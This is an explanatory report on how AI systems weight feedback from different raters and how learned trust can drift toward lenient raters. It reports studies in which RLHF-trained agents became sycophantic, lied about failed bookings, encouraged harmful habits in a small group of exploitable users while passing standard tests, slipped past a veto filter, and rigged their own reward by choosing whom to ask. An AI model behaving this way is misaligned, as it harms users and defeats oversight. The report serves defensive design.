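# Fixed and slowly updated priors on trust in feedback providers

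## How learned trust can drift towards lenient raters

A prior on trust is a designer's advance assumption about how reliable each source of feedback to an AI system is. The system may hold that assumption fixed or revise it slowly as judgements from each source accumulate. A system that learns from several people or models at once needs such a prior because it has to weight each one's feedback. If it sets these weights from its own data alone, it can come to rely most on whoever approves most often.

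Developers commonly use feedback to shape large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Once a model has learned to predict text, its developers collect judgements of its outputs from feedback providers, or raters, who may be paid annotators, ordinary users or other AI models. Nobody can rate every output, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict from these judgements how good an output is. The original model, here called the agent, then learns by trial and error to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

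Standard RLHF pools the preferences of many annotators and drops their identities, so the reward model is fitted to an average rater who corresponds to no actual one, according to *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models. The alternative is to keep the identities and learn how far to trust each rater. Trust here means the learner's estimate of the probability that a rater's verdict is correct. The learner uses it to compute a rater weight, which is the influence that the rater's feedback has on the learned reward. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies this idea to LLMs by estimating each annotator's reliability together with the true preference, which nobody observes directly.

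The prior is the distribution of trust that a learner assumes before a rater has given any verdicts, and the posterior is the distribution it holds after counting the evidence. A strong prior keeps the posterior close to its starting point for a long time. With a weak prior or none, the posterior follows the evidence, so it matters much more whether that evidence measures accuracy or something else.

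### A careful rater and a lenient rater

Suppose 60% of an agent's outputs deserve approval, and two raters judge them. The careful rater is right 90% of the time, on good and bad outputs alike. The lenient rater approves everything, so is right 60% of the time. Anyone who knew the correct verdicts would set trust at 0.90 for the careful rater and 0.60 for the lenient one.

The learner does not know the correct verdicts. It does have a reward model, and a cheap way to score a rater is to count how often the rater agrees with that model. Suppose now that the reward model has come to approve 95% of outputs regardless of merit. The lenient rater, who approves every output, agrees with the model whenever the model approves, which gives a score of 0.95. The careful rater approves 90% of the good outputs and 10% of the bad ones:

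0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.58

and rejects the other 0.42. Since the model's verdict has nothing to do with merit, the two coincide only by chance. They both approve, or both reject, with probability

0.58 × 0.95 + 0.42 × 0.05 = 0.551 + 0.021 ≈ 0.57.

A rater's score now depends only on the fraction of outputs they approve, regardless of accuracy. A rater who approves a fraction *a* scores 0.95*a* + 0.05(1 − *a*), or 0.05 + 0.90*a*. A flawless rater, who approves exactly the 60% of outputs that deserve it, would score 0.59, while someone who approved 80% at random would score 0.77.

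The gap grows when trust scores are converted into weights. One common rule gives each rater a weight of ln(*t*/(1 − *t*)), where *t* is trust, so that a rater no better than a coin toss has no influence. Applied to the true accuracies, the rule gives the careful rater a weight of 2.20 and the lenient rater 0.41, a ratio of about five to one. Applied to the agreement scores, it gives the careful rater 0.29 and the lenient rater 2.94, a ratio of about ten to one in the lenient rater's favour. In trust drift, trust shifts in this way towards some raters for reasons other than their accuracy.

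### Two feedback loops

The example starts from a reward model that is already too generous. Two feedback loops can produce one, and then keep it that way.

In the first loop, trusted raters shape the reward model, and the reward model then scores the raters. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, whose method learns reward and trust together, point out that it judges an expert's quality relative to whatever ranking the reward model currently encodes. A small calculation shows where this can lead. Let the reward model copy the two raters' tendencies in proportion to their weights, let its mistakes be independent of theirs, and recompute trust and weights after each round. With equal weights at the start, the model approves 95% of good outputs (the average of 100% and 90%) and 55% of bad ones (the average of 100% and 10%), or 79% overall. The lenient rater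 therefore scores 0.79. The careful rater scores

0.60 × (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05) + 0.40 × (0.10 × 0.55 + 0.90 × 0.45) = 0.70.

The lenient rater is already ahead, and the next reward model leans further that way.

| Round | Lenient rater's share of the weight | Trust in the lenient rater | Trust in the careful rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
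| Final level | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.62 |

The trust in the lenient rater is also the reward model's approval rate, so the process ends with a model that approves 94% of outputs, close to the 95% assumed above. Other starting points lead to the same result. If the designer begins with all the weight on the careful rater, the first reward model approves 58% of outputs. The lenient rater agrees with it 58% of the time, which is better than a coin toss, so it gets a little weight. That raises the approval rate, which in turn raises the lenient rater's score. After enough rounds the share is again 0.85. A sensible starting value therefore doesn't prevent the drift unless something keeps trust near that value.

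Trust does not always drift towards lenient raters, because the outcome depends on who is in the pool. If a second careful rater joins the first, the same calculation gives the lenient rater about 0.26 of the weight, slightly less than an equal share. For a related reason, Hosseini and colleagues assume that reliable experts outnumber adversarial ones. A designer who draws feedback from millions of users cannot assume that most of them are careful raters.

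The second loop runs through the agent, which learns to produce what trusted raters approve. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this step for one source of undeserved approval, sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. They show that training against a reward in effect multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Any trait that is more common among high-reward responses then becomes more common in the agent's behaviour, whether or not anyone wanted it. If raters tend to prefer agreement to correction, the reward model learns that preference and training amplifies it.

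To see how often this condition holds, they took questions in which the user states a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. On the prompts where agreement scored higher, sycophancy rose with the number of answers to choose from, and on the rest it fell. Optimisation therefore strengthens whatever bias the raters have put into the reward, whether towards agreement or correction, so the choice of rater weights matters more as training goes on.

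The second loop also feeds the first. A reward model that approves 95% of outputs regardless of merit gives the agent no reason to produce good ones, so quality may slip. Suppose the share of outputs that deserve approval falls from 60% to 40%. The lenient rater is now right only 40% of the time but still scores 0.95. The careful rater, still right 90% of the time, now approves only 42% of outputs (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.10), so their agreement with the reward model drops from 0.57 to 0.43. The careful rater loses trust because they noticed the decline. Since trust below 0.5 becomes a negative weight under the rule above, the learner would begin to count the careful rater's approval against an output.

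### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of approval outweighing other signals in a deployed system involves GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

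OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on 2 May. OpenAI trains its models against several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. The company believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift, because it can favour agreeable answers.

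The primary signal corresponds to the careful rater, and the thumbs data is closer to the lenient one. Before launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it according to aggregate measures that included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI had thus judged the update partly by a source much like the new training signal, which is similar to a lenient reward model giving high scores to a lenient rater.

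The parallel goes no further, because OpenAI describes no trust score for individual raters, and nothing in its account suggests that the training process shifted weight from one source to another. People changed the mix of signals. OpenAI made several changes at once and presents its explanation as an early assessment, so the incident is not enough to tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data. It does show that a deployed model's character can change within one update when approval gains influence, and that tests that also rely on approval may miss the change.

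*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Meta of three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on a model of "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Raising the Love weight from 0 to 0.1 brought 9.7% more Love reactions in a live test and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%. At a weight of 0.3, the reactions rose by 28% and helpfulness fell by 16%. Users often give hearts at the end of a conversation, and the version with the highest Love weight began ending conversations unprompted, with repeated goodbyes. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Here too the designers set the weights by hand. But because only the Love weight varied, the trial shows what the GPT-4o account leaves uncertain, that putting more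 weight on easy approval produced more approval and less help.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of Meta's social chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found that a model of thumbs-up clicks was unsuitable as a direct training target, partly because users tend to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They kept trained annotators as the primary source of reward and used the click data only as an additional score when choosing training examples. The team itself decided how much to trust each source as a whole, and kept that decision fixed.

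### Simulated users who reward bad behaviour

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far an agent can go when it trains on the approval of people who give it too easily. They simulated the users because using real ones would have been costly and ethically doubtful. One language model played the users and rated the agent's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, trained the agent on both, and repeated the cycle.

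The experiments used four settings. In one, a user with a problem such as gambling or drug use talks to a chatbot therapist and responds well to encouragement. In another, the agent tries to book a ticket with a tool that always fails, and the user cannot see the failure. The other two involved advice on risky behaviour and political questions. The agent began as a safety-trained model that behaved almost entirely well in most settings. Within a few cycles, it was encouraging theft and substance abuse and reporting bookings that had never gone through.

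In those runs every user gave feedback that the agent could exploit. The researchers then mixed the population in the therapy setting, so that most users rewarded honest advice and a minority rewarded encouragement of the harmful habit. Even when the minority was 2%, the agent learned to identify those users from their background descriptions and behave badly only with them. In one variant the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the agent still learned to encourage the habit in users who liked red. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the agent trained with 2% exploitable users and the agent before training.

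In the two-rater example, lenient raters do damage by gaining a large share of the total weight. In this result they had almost none, but the agent treated them separately from other users. The researchers' online summary, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, suggests that the absolute number of exploitable examples may matter more than their share, provided the agent can tell the users apart. If so, modestly reducing the weight of lenient raters will not be enough when the agent knows who will judge it. Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators are a safer source of feedback in this respect, because the agent generally knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it and can use only tricks that work on average.

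The team also tried using a second model to veto harmful conversations, removing them from the training data. This often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version of the method was clearly best, and it failed in two ways. In the booking setting, the agent stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making them, which the veto model did not flag. In the therapy setting, the veto model caught most of the harmful conversations, yet the agent still became harmful. It had learned from the milder conversations that passed the filter, where slightly more indulgent replies got slightly higher ratings, and it extended that pattern. Filtering outputs therefore leaves part of the problem in place as long as more indulgent replies still get higher ratings in the remaining data.

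These experiments are again only an analogy for trust weights, because the system took every user's rating at face value and had no trust score that could drift. The users were simulated and some situations were contrived (the booking tool never worked), so the results do not measure how many real people would reward such behaviour. The experiments do show that the second feedback loop can take hold quickly, even from a well-behaved starting point. A learned trust score could have slowed the loop or sped it up, depending on how the learner scored the raters. If it scored them by agreement with a reward model trained on the same ratings, the exploitable users could have looked perfectly reliable.

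### Where a designer can intervene

The remedies act at different points in the loops. The most direct is to score raters on audited items, which are outputs whose correct verdict is known independently of the raters. In the running example, this returns the careful rater to 0.90 and the lenient one to 0.60. Audited items are expensive, and there may be few of them for any one rater. When they are scarce, a prior can keep trust near a chosen value until enough evidence arrives to move it. Where the system learns rater weights directly in training, a penalty on their distance from chosen values has a similar effect. Caps limit how much trust may change in one update and in total. All three restraints also slow the learning of real differences between raters, and neither a prior nor a cap on each update can make up for bad evidence indefinitely. If the lenient rater keeps scoring 0.95, that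 evidence will eventually outweigh an ordinary prior of finite strength.

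## Deciding what counts as evidence about a rater

Enough bad evidence eventually outweighs a prior, so a designer must first decide which events can change trust in a rater. Most learners could use any of four kinds of evidence: the reward a rater gives, agreement with the learner's own model, agreement with other raters, or correctness on audited items. The choice matters because these can rank the same raters in opposite orders. The table gives the scores of the careful rater and the lenient rater from the earlier example.

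| Evidence | Careful rater | Lenient rater | How a rater can raise the score without being more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward, with +1 for approval and −1 for rejection | 0.16 | 1.00 | Approve more, or give larger rewards |
| Agreement with a reward model that approves 95% of outputs | 0.57 | 0.95 | Copy the model |
| Average agreement with the others, in a pool of one careful and two lenient raters | 0.58 | 0.79 | Copy the majority |
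| Correctness on audited items | 0.90 | 0.60 | Recognise the audited items and take care only there |

### Reward received

Reward is evidence about a rater that the learner already has. But a high total can come from good outputs or from a generous rater, and the learner cannot distinguish the two. A learner that trusts whoever rewards it most would probably come to favour generous raters.

Mesto and Cruz (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, report the reverse. They simulated a student agent crossing a grid to a fixed goal, with advice on its moves from five teachers. The teachers were programs that had learned the same task, each with its own reward for reaching the goal and penalty per step. The student always consulted the teacher with the highest cumulative reward. The researchers varied how often a teacher was available and how often the advice was right, and ran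 each of the 25 combinations 50 times.

| Teacher | Reward at the goal | Reward per step | Share of selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reward | +100 | −0.1 | 1.49% |
| Low penalty | +10 | −0.01 | 5.35% for these three together |
| Balanced | +10 | −0.1 | |
| High penalty | +10 | −1.0 | |
| Conservative | +5 | −0.05 | 93.16% |

The preference for the conservative teacher appeared within 100 training episodes and held in 24 of the 25 combinations. Mesto and Cruz offer two reasons. The first is that the student values consistency over high but variable rewards, but the selection rule is a plain sum with no penalty for variability. The second is that early in training, when the student mostly fails, teachers with small step penalties build up better totals and so get chosen again. But this would favor the low-penalty teacher, which gives a higher total than the conservative teacher on every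 route. A successful route of *n* steps earns 10 − 0.01*n* from the low-penalty teacher and 5 − 0.05*n* from the conservative one, and a failed route incurs only a fifth of the conservative teacher's step penalty.

Early lock-in probably explains part of the result. The rule compares totals, not averages, so once a teacher's total turns positive, the student keeps consulting that teacher and the total keeps growing, while the other totals stay the same. This would explain why one teacher received nearly all the consultations, but not why it was the conservative one. While the student is failing, each consultation lowers the consulted teacher's total, and the student moves to the teacher whose total is least negative. It therefore consults teachers in inverse proportion to their step penalties. If nothing else differed, and ignoring any penalty for running out of time, the low-penalty teacher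 would get about 71% of these early consultations and the conservative teacher about 14%, so lock-in should also usually have favoured the low-penalty teacher.

Something else must have differed. The teachers trained from different starting squares and with different rates of random exploration, so the conservative teacher may have given better advice. The student may also have recorded its reward on one common scale. If so, the profiles mattered only through the advice they produced. Swapping the starting squares and exploration rates between profiles would help to settle this, as would replacing the total with an average. Until someone runs these tests, the experiment is weak evidence for a natural preference for caution. It is better evidence that a learner's selection rule can lead it to place almost all its trust in one source, even if that source is not the most generous.

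### Agreement with the learner's own model

Agreement with the learner's model is nearly as easy to measure. *Some people aren't worth listening to* (Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple version of it for a program that sorts documents into categories and retrains on corrections from the staff who use it. Each document goes to one person, so there is no second opinion to compare. A user's trust score is the fraction of their labels that match the program's own. The program then learns only from users whose score exceeds a threshold or the average.

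The researchers tested this on newsgroup messages and news articles, with simulated users and a program that had first trained on a batch of correct labels. In one test, four users were always right and one consistently confused certain categories. On the news articles, ignoring users with below-average trust worked as well as knowing in advance who was reliable. On the newsgroup messages it did less well, and occasionally worse than trusting everyone. Lockhart and colleagues suspect that early mistakes by the program made it disagree with reliable users, which lowered its trust in them to below average. The program then stopped learning from the people who could have corrected it, so the error could persist through all later rounds.

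The same paper describes a practical setting in which a user who accepts a label sends nothing back, and the program counts silence as confirmation. The trust formula would therefore give a perfect score to a user who never looks at the documents. The simulations did not include such a user, though there might be one in a busy office.

Under this rule, trust drifts toward raters who share the model's bias. If the reward model rejected 95% of outputs at random, a rater who approves a fraction *a* would score 0.95 − 0.90*a*, so a rater who rejects everything would score highest.

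Philosophers have studied the same problem in human testimony. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) distinguishes outcome-based estimates of reliability, which compare a source's past reports with what turned out to be true, from expectation-based estimates, which compare reports with what the listener already believes. In one model the paper examines, the listener updates belief in a claim and trust in its source together. If the listener starts with belief 0.50 and average trust 0.67, and a liar asserts the same falsehood three times, belief in the falsehood rises to 0.67, then 0.80, then 0.90. Trust stays at 0.67 after the first report, because the listener had no opinion to compare it with, but rises to 0.70 after the second, because the listener's belief in the falsehood was already 0.67.

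Merdes and colleagues simulated listeners who received ten reports on a claim from one source, with sources ranging from a perfect liar to a perfect witness. Listeners who began with mild trust and no knowledge of the claim could not detect a consistent liar. Those who updated their trust ended up with beliefs hardly more accurate than those of a listener who kept it fixed at 0.66. Telling the listeners how often such claims are true helped one kind of listener judge how far to trust the source, but made its beliefs more accurate only in some conditions.

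*Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) extended the comparison to groups. Fixed trust and expectation-based updating were again about equally accurate. But expectation-based updating could leave some members certain of a claim and others certain of its opposite, even when they never communicated, which did not happen with fixed trust. A learner that rates many different outputs has more evidence than a listener who hears about a single claim, so the results do not transfer directly. They suggest that fixing trust may do little harm when the only evidence available is agreement with the learner's own opinions.

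### Agreement with other raters

Comparing raters with one another doesn't use the learner's model, but it requires several verdicts on each output. It works when most raters are careful and their mistakes are independent. In a pool of two careful raters and one lenient one, each careful rater has an average agreement of 0.70 with the others, compared with 0.58 for the lenient rater. With two lenient raters and one careful one, the lenient raters have the higher average agreement.

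Independence is the harder condition to meet when the raters are AI models. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual writing, includes scores from three AI judges and three people. The correlations between AI judges ran from 0.79 to 0.86, and those between people from 0.69 to 0.72. If both groups were measuring the same quality and the AI judges just had less random error, the correlation between a judge and a person should be about 0.76. It averages 0.64 for the two people whose scores *M-GATE* compares with each judge's. Some of the agreement between AI judges therefore probably comes from a tendency they share with one another but not with people.

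Raters can also share knowledge that has gone out of date. In *The Consensus Paradox*, Mesto and Cruz (2026) had four expert teachers guide an agent in a grid where the goal kept moving. The methods of combining advice that produced the most agreement succeeded least often, 32.3% of the time, compared with 34.5% for picking a teacher at random. The gap is small, but in that setting agreement was not a sign of good advice.

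A subtler score asks how much one person's answer helps to predict another's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this idea, called peer prediction, to language models. A separate model predicts a target's answer twice, with and without seeing the source's answer, and the source earns the difference in log probability:

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

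When applied to verdicts, this method handles lenient raters well. Someone who always approves scores zero because their verdicts give no information about anyone else's. If the prediction model accounts for the raters' habits, a careful rater paired with another careful rater scores about 0.21 on average, using natural logarithms. But a lone careful rater among lenient ones also scores zero, because the others always approve and there is nothing left to predict.

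Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone shares the same prior beliefs, honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by answering dishonestly while the others are honest. If prior beliefs differ, the result holds approximately for a large pool drawn from one population. In their experiments, training on these scores restored most of the truthfulness that a model had lost through malicious training, even when the predicting model was tiny. The proof does not guarantee that honest answers are correct. Two raters who both sincerely prefer long outputs would predict each other well and score highly.

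### Correctness on audited items

Audited items measure what trust is supposed to represent. They correspond to the outcome-based estimates in the philosophical literature. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test, whose makers can count how often a positive result was right. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark of negotiation between language models, followed this approach when choosing AI judges. It compared eight candidates and chose among them by human-validated accuracy, since reasonable judges may disagree on subjective questions. For judging lies, it also used each side's private instructions, which supplied the facts. Building situations with known facts often takes less work than establishing the truth about an output afterwards.

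The main drawback is the number of items needed. With twenty items, a rater with accuracy 0.90 is likely to score above one with accuracy 0.60, but separating 0.90 from 0.85 by two standard errors takes roughly 350 items per rater. Also, for many open-ended outputs, nobody can supply a correct verdict.

Raters' accuracy also depends on the mix of audited items. If 95% of the outputs deserve approval, the lenient rater is right 95% of the time and beats the careful one. If half do, the lenient rater's accuracy falls to 50% while the careful rater's stays at 90%. The designer should therefore include enough bad outputs to tell the two raters apart. Audited items should also look like ordinary ones, so that raters cannot save their effort for the audit.

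### Why trust should not move predictably

A learner with a correct model of its evidence has no reason to expect its trust to rise or fall. Suppose it thinks a new rater is equally likely to have accuracy 0.90 or 0.60, so that trust is 0.75. A correct verdict on an audited item raises the probability of the higher accuracy from 0.50 to 0.60, and trust to 0.78. An incorrect verdict lowers them to 0.20 and 0.66. The learner expects a correct verdict with probability 0.75, so its expected trust after the verdict is

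0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.66 = 0.75.

This follows from the rules of probability for any Bayesian learner. If the learner could foresee that the next verdict would raise its trust on average, it should have raised its trust already. Statisticians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value equals its current value.

The expectation is based on the learner's own beliefs. Trust in a careful rater will tend to rise, and someone who knew the rater was careful could have predicted this, but that is ordinary learning. Information the learner already holds should not predict the change. If the same learner treats agreement with the generous reward model as correctness, its expected trust after one verdict is 0.77 for the lenient rater and 0.73 for the careful one. The average across the two hardly moves, so a designer who watched only the average would notice nothing. But the raters' approval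 rates, which the learner has on record, predict who will gain. The learner has a wrong model of how feedback arises, because it assumes that a verdict matching the reward model is correct.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this principle into a test for language models. They recorded the confidence a model expressed at the start and end of its reasoning, then fitted a straight line that used the starting value to predict the change. A positive slope violates the principle and means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. They found such violations widely, in forecasts, debates about values and judgements of academic papers, and larger violations went with less accurate forecasts. For trust scores, a positive slope would mean that raters who are already trusted tend to gain more trust, as in the first feedback loop.

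Passing the martingale test does not show that a learner sets its trust well. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes the martingale property as a necessary condition for Bayesian learning from data whose order carries no information. A learner that never changes its trust passes the test even if its fixed value is a poor one.

### When the agent chooses whom to ask

In the examples so far, the agent's actions don't affect which verdicts it receives. An agent that can choose its raters can also choose its evidence. This can be useful. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* describes algorithms that decide when to ask and which teacher to consult, and that outperformed simpler methods in recommending papers and testing vaccines. But choosing raters also lets the agent steer what it learns.

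Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two properties that would limit such steering. They treat a learning process as a rule that gives a probability to each possible reward function after any history of actions and observations. The process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function at the end is the same whatever strategy the agent follows. It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on the environment, and the agent's history merely helps it to infer which environment it is in:

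P(reward function | history) = Σ P(reward function | environment) × P(environment | history),

with the sum running over possible environments. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse can fail.

In their example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, and accepts the answer of whichever parent it asks. Banking pays 10 and medicine pays 1. The child's beliefs about its parents determine which property holds.

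| The child's belief before asking | The learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable |

When the parents agree, asking either one reveals the same fact. If the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the child can choose its own career by choosing which parent to ask. If each parent instead chooses an answer by an independent coin toss, the chance of banking is one half whomever the child asks, so the child cannot change the expected result. But when the tosses differ, the career still depends on which parent the child asked, and no fact settles which career is right.

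Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid with this structure. When both parents were certain to say doctor, the agent avoided asking them. Without asking, it kept giving the two careers equal weight, so it went for the banker's money and credited itself with 4.9. Judged by the answer the parents would have given, it earned −0.1, when it could have earned 0.9. In the coin-toss case, the agent asked the father because he was nearer. The researchers had made the mother's answer the correct one, and by that standard the agent earned 2.45 on average, compared with 5.0 for an agent that asked her.

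An agent that decides which rater sees which output can manipulate trust scores in a similar way, even when the scores are based on audited items. It can send a lenient rater mostly good outputs. The rater correctly approves them and gains trust, which later gives more weight to the rater's approval of bad outputs. The designer can prevent this by assigning audited items to raters at random.

### Does a fixed prior make learning uninfluenceable?

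A fixed prior doesn't stop the agent from steering trust if trust still updates from that prior, because the agent can still affect the evidence. A stronger prior only makes steering take longer. If trust itself is fixed, the agent can't change a rater's weight, but the process can still be riggable. This is true even in the example of the child, whose trust is already fixed because it believes either parent completely, before and after asking.

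Even with fixed weights, the agent can still influence the raters' verdicts. Suppose the weights are fixed according to the raters' true accuracies, which gives the careful rater 84% of the total, and the reward model copies the two raters in proportion. It approves about 24% of bad outputs: 0.84 × 0.10 from the careful rater and 0.16 × 1.00 from the lenient one. If the agent finds a style of writing that fools the careful rater into approving half of all bad outputs, that figure rises to 58% without any change in the trust scores. In Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users, the agent also learned to exploit certain users although the system never adjusted anyone's weight.

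Armstrong and colleagues propose to make any learning process uninfluenceable by having the agent learn what it would have learned if it had followed some default strategy. In the grid, the default was to go to the mother, so her answer counted whether or not the agent asked her. A designer can approximate this by choosing the raters and collecting their verdicts on a fixed set of outputs before the agent can affect either. However, those verdicts may provide little evidence about the new kinds of output that the agent later produces.

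Uninfluenceable learning also does not guarantee a good reward function. If the designer fixes the goal in advance as "obtain as many approvals as possible", the agent has nothing to learn about its goal and so cannot influence that learning, but it still has a strong incentive to manipulate the people who approve.

Keeping trust completely fixed has another drawback. Armstrong and colleagues observe that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a designer who wants a strict guarantee against rigging must settle a great deal in advance. A designer who may need to correct a mistaken trust value later has to accept some risk of influence, but can reduce it by updating trust only on audited items that were randomly assigned.

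## Setting a prior for one rater

After deciding which verdicts count as evidence about a rater, a designer must decide how many it should take to change the learner's trust. The usual tool is the Beta distribution, a family of curves over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Before seeing any real verdicts, the learner credits the rater with α imagined correct ones and β imagined wrong ones. The mean is α/(α + β), and larger values of α and β concentrate the curve around it, as *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) explains. Beta(7, 3) and Beta(70, 30) both have a mean of 0.70, but Beta(70, 30) is much narrower.

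To update, the learner adds one to α for each verdict it scores as correct and one to β for each it scores as wrong. It is easier to think in terms of the prior mean *m* and the prior strength n0, which is the total α + β. After *n* verdicts, of which *s* scored as correct,

trust = (n0 × *m* + *s*) / (n0 + *n*).

Trust is a weighted average of the prior mean *m* and the rater's observed success rate. When the rater has given n0 verdicts, trust is halfway between the two. A fixed prior is the limit as n0 goes to infinity, where trust stays at *m* whatever the rater does. In practice, the designer sets trust to a constant and leaves out the update.

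Suppose the designer gives both raters from the running example a starting trust of 0.70. The learner then compares 100 verdicts from each rater with the generous reward model's and counts each agreement as a success. The lenient rater gets 95 successes and the careful rater gets 57.

| Prior strength n0 | Trust in the lenient rater | Trust in the careful rater | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no prior) | 0.950 | 0.570 | 0.380 |
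| 20 | 0.908 | 0.592 | 0.317 |
| 200 | 0.783 | 0.657 | 0.127 |
| Infinite (fixed) | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 |

The strong prior removes two thirds of the gap but leaves the order wrong. No finite n0 can correct the order, because two raters with the same prior and the same number of verdicts always rank in the order of their scores. The prior also shrinks real differences just as much. If the 100 verdicts were on audited items, n0 = 200 would put the careful rater at 0.767 and the lenient one at 0.667, although their true accuracies are 0.90 and 0.60. A later section covers how to choose the n0 that best balances these errors.

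### How long a prior holds

The same formula shows how long a prior can resist biased evidence. Let *p* be the rate at which the rater's verdicts score as correct, and let *c* be a level of trust that the designer does not want the rater to pass. On average, trust reaches *c* when

(n0 × *m* + *n* × *p*) / (n0 + *n*) = *c*,

which rearranges to

*n* = n0 × (*c* − *m*) / (*p* − *c*).

For the lenient rater, *m* is 0.70 and *p* is 0.95. If *c* is 0.85, the fraction is 0.15/0.10, so the prior holds for 1.5 × n0 verdicts. That is 30 verdicts at n0 = 20 and 300 at n0 = 200. Doubling n0 doubles the number of verdicts, but trust still climbs towards 0.95.

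Deserved trust can take longer to build than undeserved trust. With audited items, the careful rater has *p* = 0.90 and reaches a trust estimate of 0.85 after 3 × n0 verdicts, twice as many as the lenient rater needs with the biased evidence.

The formula counts verdicts regardless of how long they took to collect. Someone who approves everything without reading it could supply 300 verdicts in an afternoon, while a careful rater might take weeks. A prior that seems strong compared with an average rater's output may be weak compared with the most prolific rater's.

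### Keeping the prior in force

For a prior to keep its influence, the evidence on the other side must stop accumulating. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives two ways to do this. The tutorial concerns a method for choosing repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs, but its arithmetic carries over to raters. One way is a sliding window, in which the learner combines the original prior with only the most recent verdicts. The other is to pull the counts back towards the prior at every step:

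α ← (1 − γ) × α + γ × α₀ + (1 if the verdict scored as correct, otherwise 0),

where α₀ is the prior's own count and γ is the share of the accumulated evidence that the learner discards each time. The rule for β is the same, with wrong verdicts in place of correct ones. If the learner applies the rule once per verdict, the real evidence levels off at the equivalent of 1/γ verdicts. At γ = 0.01 that is 100, so the values in the table become permanent. With n0 = 200, the lenient rater stops at about 0.783 however long the bias lasts. To keep that rater below 0.85 indefinitely, the retained evidence must stay below 1.5 × n0 verdicts, which requires γ above 1/300 for n0 = 200 and above 1/30 for n0 = 20.

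*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) uses clock time instead. Its system, Cairn, collects ratings of tools, data sources and AI agents, and halves the weight of each rating every three days. If a trust score for raters worked this way, the verdicts of someone giving 10 a day would have the combined weight of about 43 new verdicts at any time, and those of someone giving 500 a day would have the weight of over 2,100. Decay by clock time therefore gives little protection against a prolific lenient rater.

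Forgetting also erases the learner's correct conclusions. In simulations of Cairn, an agent that the system had identified as bad received little traffic, so its old ratings faded and its score drifted back towards the prior. Other agents then used it again, and the system had to identify it a second time. Decay also did not protect the scores from bad evidence. When agents that gave all their peers the lowest rating approached half the population, the system wrongly flagged nearly all the honest agents.

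Forgetting is justified in principle when the rater changes, for example through fatigue or new instructions. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) shows that if the quantity being estimated drifts in a simple way, correct Bayesian updating itself discounts old data geometrically and returns to the prior mean when recent data are scarce. If the quantity does not drift, discounting wastes information. Gulati, Wang and Au (2026), in *When May a Bandit Leave Its Anchor?*, therefore keep two Beta distributions for each option, one with the full history and one with discounting, and act on the discounted one only after a statistical test finds evidence of change. The test did not always help. Removing it increased losses by 38.4% on one set of problems but reduced them by 7.5% on another.

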